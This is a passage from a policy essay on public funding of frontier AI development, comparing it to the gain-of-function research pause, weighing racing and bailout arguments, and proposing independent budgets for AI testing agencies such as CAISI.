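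The pause covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to produce a dangerous virus, so officials could act before one existed. The same test would suit AI research, where a funding agency also has to judge a project before it has a result. The government's definition was too broad at first. The National Institutes of Health told researchers on about 20 projects to stop, then exempted roughly half of them. After a long expert review, the government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began assessing risky proposals one by one.

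Privately funded scientists were free to continue during the funding pause. The government asked them to stop voluntarily but had no funding to withhold from them. This gap was tolerable in virology because public agencies pay for much of the research. But almost all the money for training frontier models is private, so a similar pause would stop some university laboratories without affecting SSI.

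In May 2025 President Trump widened the financial penalty by ordering agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research and to write new terms into life-science grants. An institution that breaks those terms can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. He also asked for a strategy to cover research done without federal money. Congress could attach a similar penalty to AI contracts, so that a company caught breaking safety terms anywhere would lose all its federal business. This would matter to companies that sell to the government, but not to SSI.

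### Safety, racing and rescues

Supporters of public funding argue that it would improve safety because officials could see unreleased models, insist on tests and pay for work that earns no profit. They are right about funding for safety research and for computing used by independent evaluators. The argument is weaker for funding of a developer's main training runs, because the agency would then share the developer's interest in announcing success, and the developer would have less need to convince sceptical investors.

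Opponents fear that public money would speed up a race. A programme designed to reach AGI before China, like the one the commission proposed, gives China a reason to spend more and leaves less time for testing at home. Supporters reply that companies are racing already, and that a government in charge could choose to slow down. It could, but officials would have difficulty explaining a delay if Congress had funded the programme to win a race. The government would have a better chance of slowing the race if it also restricted private projects and reached an agreement with China.

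The third argument concerns bailouts. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that no technology company is "too big to fail" in the way that banks were in 2008, and that failure is a normal part of Silicon Valley. This is reasonable if one laboratory fails for its own reasons, but less convincing if several fail together because they share investors and suppliers. If Nvidia had to honour its guarantee on OpenAI's leases just as its other customers stopped buying chips, the losses could reach pension funds and lenders. A government can prepare for that without promising to help, by publishing a rule that any emergency money will keep essential services running and protect model weights, and that shareholders will lose their investment first.

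### Funding the overseers instead

Funding a developer and funding its overseers have very different effects, and overseers usually cost far less. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. At October's average H100 rental price, that would pay for about a twentieth of one training run of 10^26 FLOP. Britain's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year, so $1 billion could run it for more than ten years. In 2025 the European Commission sought outside technical help with AI safety under contracts worth about €9 million, compared with the €20 billion it wants for gigafactories.

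An agency that both funds and regulates projects may protect the ones it has paid for. America's Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, after critics complained that promotion had weakened its attention to safety. The Senate bill S. 2938 would recreate this problem by putting the Energy Department in charge of testing frontier developers' systems. Those developers include OpenAI and Anthropic, which are giving computing and models to the department's Genesis Mission, so the department could lose a partner if a test went badly.

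Moving the tests to CAISI would not remove the conflict of interest, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which holds the government's shares in Intel and has been negotiating further stakes in chip companies. Congress could instead give the testers a separate multi-year budget, a director whom neither secretary can dismiss over an unwelcome result, and a duty to report directly to Congress. Courts might strike down the protection against dismissal, so the separate budget and the reporting duty are the safer parts of the design.
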